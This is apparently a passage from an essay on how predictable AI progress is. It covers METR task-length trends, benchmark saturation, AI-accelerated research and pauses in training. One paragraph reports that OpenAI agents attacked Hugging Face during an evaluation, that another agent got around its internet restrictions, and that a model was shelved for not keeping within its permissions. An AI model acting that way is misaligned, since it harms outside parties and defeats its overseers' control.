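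To do better, she would have needed to foresee the change in slope, which came shortly before the first "reasoning" models. OpenAI and others trained these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Researchers had long known the general method, but hardly anyone outside the companies could have known in 2023 that it would work so well on language models, or when. Popper's argument applies here because the forecast depended on the results of unfinished research.

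The index was much easier to forecast while it grew steadily. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score. Once the new rate had lasted for some time, a forecaster could have predicted the index very accurately a year ahead, but one successful year is little evidence that the rate will hold for the next three.

Small errors in forecasting the index can also mean large errors in forecasting what AI systems can do. The writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that every five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the task length that METR measures at 80% success. At 15 points a year, task length doubles every four months, which matches recent estimates. The forecast made in 2023 would have been 14 points too low on the index, so by the same rule its task length would have been too short by a factor of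 about seven.

### When tests run out before progress does

A benchmark can become useless while the systems it measures are still improving. Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains extremely hard mathematical problems, and the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the test saturated. A forecaster at launch could not have used it to follow progress over the next three years, even if she had judged the trend accurately.

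METR reached the same point more gradually. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, its few failures can't show whether its limit is 20 hours or 200. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

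Adding longer tasks would extend the test's usefulness, but doubling a task's length also doubles the work needed to time people on it. METR typically has about four people attempt a task, so timing a 160-hour task takes 640 hours of skilled work, and timing 31 such tasks takes about ten person-years. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, making the longest tasks ten times longer keeps the test useful for only another 13 months.

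METR published new measurements of AI capabilities in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

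The new tasks let METR keep measuring, but they also change what it measures. If a forecast made in January 2026 turns out wrong on the new tasks, it may be unclear whether the error came from misjudging AI or from the change in tasks.

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Even a correct forecast of METR's measure may be of little use for predicting how AI will perform on work outside the test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, but the length of task AI could complete differed greatly between them. METR expects these lengths to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

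Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with records of how AI companies use their own systems. He estimates that AI agents at OpenAI complete 80% of research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and that agents at Google do the same for tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolations from METR's chart and Epoch's index give task lengths 33 and 41 times greater. METR's researchers had expected a gap of at most tenfold, because people who know a project work faster than the outsiders METR timed.

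Naam also argues that real task lengths are growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Whether he is right depends on the success rate used to define task length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these figures suggests that the length of task agents complete 50% of the time grew from roughly 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The length they complete 80% of the time grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's claim.

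These calculations are rough, especially for 80%, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the data. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder work as the agents improved. But the calculations show that a forecaster who asks what AI can do half the time will see rapid growth, while one who needs it to be reliable will see very little growth in the same record.

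### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike solar panels, AI systems now help to develop their successors. If they speed up research, the trend will steepen, and the resulting systems may steepen it further.

A small change of this kind is almost impossible to detect at first. Suppose that task length starts by doubling in four months. In one case, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in another it takes 10% more:

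| Each doubling takes | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 7-fold | 110-fold |
| The same time | 8-fold | 510-fold |
| 10% less time than the last | 10-fold | 3.8-million-fold |

After one year the highest figure is about one and a half times the lowest, a difference well within METR's margin of error. After three years it is more than 30,000 times the lowest. The shrinking doubling times add up to 40 months, so task length would become infinite at that point if the pattern held. Some limit would break the pattern first, but the past trend doesn't show which limit or when. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can make dramatic differences to dates.

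The best evidence that the feedback has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

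Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Epoch's index, which covers all companies' public models, rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, showing hardly any acceleration.

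Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, progress as a whole could be only twice as fast, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes half as long. OpenAI's figures suggest that many slow parts remain. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

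Forecasters did not expect an effect this large. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, informed people badly misjudged the speed of AI research less than a year ahead. If it is too high, specialists with unusual access couldn't accurately measure the present speed, which makes forecasting it even harder.

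### Chips, power and decisions to stop

Limits on computing could instead slow the trend. If the computing power used to train the largest models quadrupled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and chip factories and power grids can't expand that quickly for long. The growth rate must eventually fall, and AI progress will slow with it unless better algorithms make up the difference. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

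Decisions by a few people can change the course of AI much faster than a shortage of electricity can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably keep to what it was allowed to do.

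Someone forecasting in mid-September that OpenAI would release its next model in October would have had good reason to be confident but would have been wrong. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. The delay probably affected the trend much less than it affected that forecast. If task length doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8% below trend. At that rate, a six-month halt by every leading company would leave it at about a third of the trend.

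Such a halt has become plausible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. A forecast of AI in 2029 therefore depends partly on which side prevails and on what accidents happen before then. Kahneman's argument about dictators applies here to some extent, because the decisions of a few powerful people don't average out.

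The forecasts can influence these decisions. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped start the campaign for a slowdown and presumably persuaded many people to invest in AI. If the campaign succeeds, the trend may end because so many people believed it would continue. Investment makes the trend more likely to continue, much as planning around Moore's law probably helped the law hold.

### Reasons to expect the trend to last

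Once a company has ordered chips, signed electricity contracts and started building a data centre, much of the computing power expected from it over the next two or three years is likely to arrive. Forecasters can find out about such projects before they affect AI, as economists could with Japan's announced tax changes. Companies can still change their plans, but abandoning a half-built data centre is expensive.

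Competition also makes the trend less vulnerable to one company's setbacks. Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the same week that newspapers reported OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days earlier. A forecast of the best score from any company is therefore safer than a forecast about one company. However, the leading developers use similar methods and depend on the same few chip makers. A new law, a war over Taiwan or an agreement to slow down could affect most of them at once.

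The trend has also continued through several changes in how companies build AI. METR's estimate for GPT-4 in March 2023 was 3.5 minutes. Extending it at the original seven-month doubling time gives 95 minutes for November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320. The trend forecast was too low by a factor of 3.4, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 91. Someone forecasting in 2023 would have had less data for estimating the rate, but even a rough estimate would have been much more accurate than assuming no change.

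### Hinton's fog

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares forecasting AI to looking into fog. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting* quotes him telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that people can see clearly for "maybe one or two years" and have no idea what comes after that. He added that nobody ten years earlier would have predicted what AI can do today. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes a longer version, in which he connects the fog with exponential growth.

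The doubling times fit his estimate quite well for the level of ability, since the fastest gives a forecast five times that of the slowest after one year and 25 times after two. But some AI forecasts stay accurate much longer than others, whereas fog hides everything beyond about the same distance. Exponential growth is hard to forecast when we don't know the rate or how long it will last. If everyone knew that task length would double every 131 days, they could forecast it for decades.

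The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at about its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI speeds up research. This range fairly describes the uncertainty, but nobody can score it without probabilities, and almost any outcome in 2030 would fall within it.

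### Which AI quantities look predictable

Few long-range AI forecasts have been scored, so any ranking of these quantities must be inferred from short records and from how errors grow. The ranking also depends on how large an error a forecaster can accept. If she extends METR's trend with a doubling time of 131 days when the true figure is 89 or 207, her forecast of task length will be off by a factor of two after nine to twelve months, and by a factor of ten after about two and a half to three years.

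Forecasts of particular benchmark scores and release dates seem useful only months ahead, because a benchmark may be saturated within a year or so and a company can cancel a release a few weeks before it is due. The same limit probably applies to forecasts of how much AI is speeding up research, since recent estimates for a single company range from almost no speedup to a threefold one.

A few quantities look predictable for perhaps two or three years. One is the computing power in data centres that companies are already building. Another is the best score on a broad index such as Epoch's, if no large slowdown or feedback effect changes how fast it rises. Forecasters can probably also give a useful range of dates for a milestone a few doublings away, such as AI completing software tasks that take a person a month. Most of these forecasts would extend a trend, so they may be no more accurate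 than a baseline that does the same.

Other questions seem unpredictable beyond a base rate even a year or two ahead, including when the slope will next change, which research will cause the change, which company will lead afterwards, and whether governments will agree to halt training. A forecaster can still give them probabilities, but METR's data won't help much. For the early 2030s, these questions matter more than the doubling time, because a halt of several years or a strong feedback effect would change the result more than changing the doubling time from 89 to 207 days would.
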